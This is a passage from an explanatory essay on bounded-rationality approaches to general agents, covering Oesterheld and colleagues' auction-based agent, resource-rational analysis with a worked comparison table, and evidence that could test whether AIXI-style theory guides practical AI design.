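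Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids its promised reward, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. For example, suppose that a hypothesis with a wealth of 2 promises 0.9 from an option that always yields 0.5, and its only rival promises 0.6 and delivers it. The first hypothesis wins three rounds and loses 0.4 in each. It then bids its remaining 0.8 and wins a fourth round, which leaves it with 0.5, so its rival can outbid it. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so the agent never stops testing the first one, but these tests become rare enough not to lower the agent's average reward.

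The agent needs little more computation than its hypotheses. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent can run in time proportional to $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ may grow as slowly as the designer likes. But if the set contains every hypothesis with running time proportional to $g(t)$, the agent itself cannot run that fast, except in trivial cases.

If the factor $q(t)$ grows slowly, an agent must wait a long time before it can run many hypotheses. Running a hundred hypotheses side by side takes about a hundred times as much computation as running one. If $q(t)$ is $\log_2 t$, an agent that works down its list in order can run the hundredth hypothesis only after about $2^{100}$ rounds. The theorem still holds, because it concerns behaviour in the limit.

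The agent also considers only the reward for the current decision. It learns to choose well between bets, but unlike AIXI, it would not give up a reward now when it could expect a larger one later.

Oesterheld and colleagues think nobody can have a theory of how an agent should best use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any problem it might face. Bounded optimality is consistent with this view because it defines a best program without giving a general method for finding it. They argue that their standard makes general agents easier to design, though it guarantees sensible behaviour only in the limit. They leave open whether the theory can help to build better real-world systems.

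### Resource-rational analysis

Resource-rational analysis comes closest to bounded optimality in practice. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed it mainly to explain human thinking. A researcher specifies the problem a person has to solve, the mental operations available, and a penalty for the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which strategy gives the best result after subtracting the penalties, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

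Suppose a person chooses between two options by imagining how each would turn out, and each comparison favours the better option with probability 0.7. The person can make one comparison, or make three or five and go with the majority.

| Comparisons | Chance of choosing the better option | Net value if each costs 0.05 | Net value if each costs 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
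| 5 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

If each comparison reduces the payoff by 0.05, the best strategy is to make one comparison and act on it, although this means choosing the worse option 30% of the time. If the reduction is 0.03, three comparisons are slightly better than five. Someone who judged these strategies against perfect rationality would see only their errors.

Unlike convergence results, this analysis ranks strategies under specified computational demands. It covers only the strategies and demands that the researcher has listed, and finding the best strategy is easy mainly because the list is short. Its models of people may also transfer poorly to machines. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that dividing 1 by 17 is hard for most people but trivial for a computer.

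None of these alternatives offers both a general design method and a performance guarantee at a given computational budget. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality provide general algorithms, but with guarantees that hold only in the limit. Resource-rational analysis and bounded optimality can rank programs at a given budget, but researchers have found the best program only in small, well-understood settings. The objection about convergence is therefore a reason not to rely on AIXI alone, but it doesn't show that another theory would organise research better.

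### Evidence that would help to settle the argument

One direct test would be to train two networks with the same amount of computation, one on text alone and the other partly on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that training on such output carried over to other artificial sequences. If it also improved performance on ordinary tasks, and the advantage grew with scale, Solomonoff's theory would have given developers a usable method. If it always helped less than using the same computation to train on text, the universal prior would look like a poor guide to what a limited learner should be trained on.

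Researchers could also test the claim that an agent's ability comes mostly from prediction. If lower log loss reliably led to better performance on long, unfamiliar tasks, that would support the view that pretraining is progress towards AIXI. Evidence against this view would be that models with equal log loss differed widely as agents because of the tasks their developers chose for later training. Genewein and colleagues report that later training, often on artificial tasks and carefully selected data, has begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. This trend is ambiguous because AIXI is a reinforcement learner too, but its prior covers all computable environments, whereas developers select the tasks they want their models to learn.

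Theory could also provide evidence before any system is built. A strong result for the programme would be a bound, derived from AIXI, that correctly predicted which of two practical designs would perform better at a given budget. The bounds for speed priors are a first step, but they require budgets far too large for such a comparison. If theorists kept proving convergence without useful rates, engineers would have little reason to consult the theory when choosing a design.

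Genewein and colleagues themselves expect that practical superintelligence might arrive before researchers have unified the theory. How developers had built it would matter for Hutter's claim. If they had used ideas from AIXI to choose their training data, planning method or tests, the programme would have helped organise the research. If theorists only described the system as an approximation of AIXI after it was built, the theory might still explain why it worked, but would not have guided its development.
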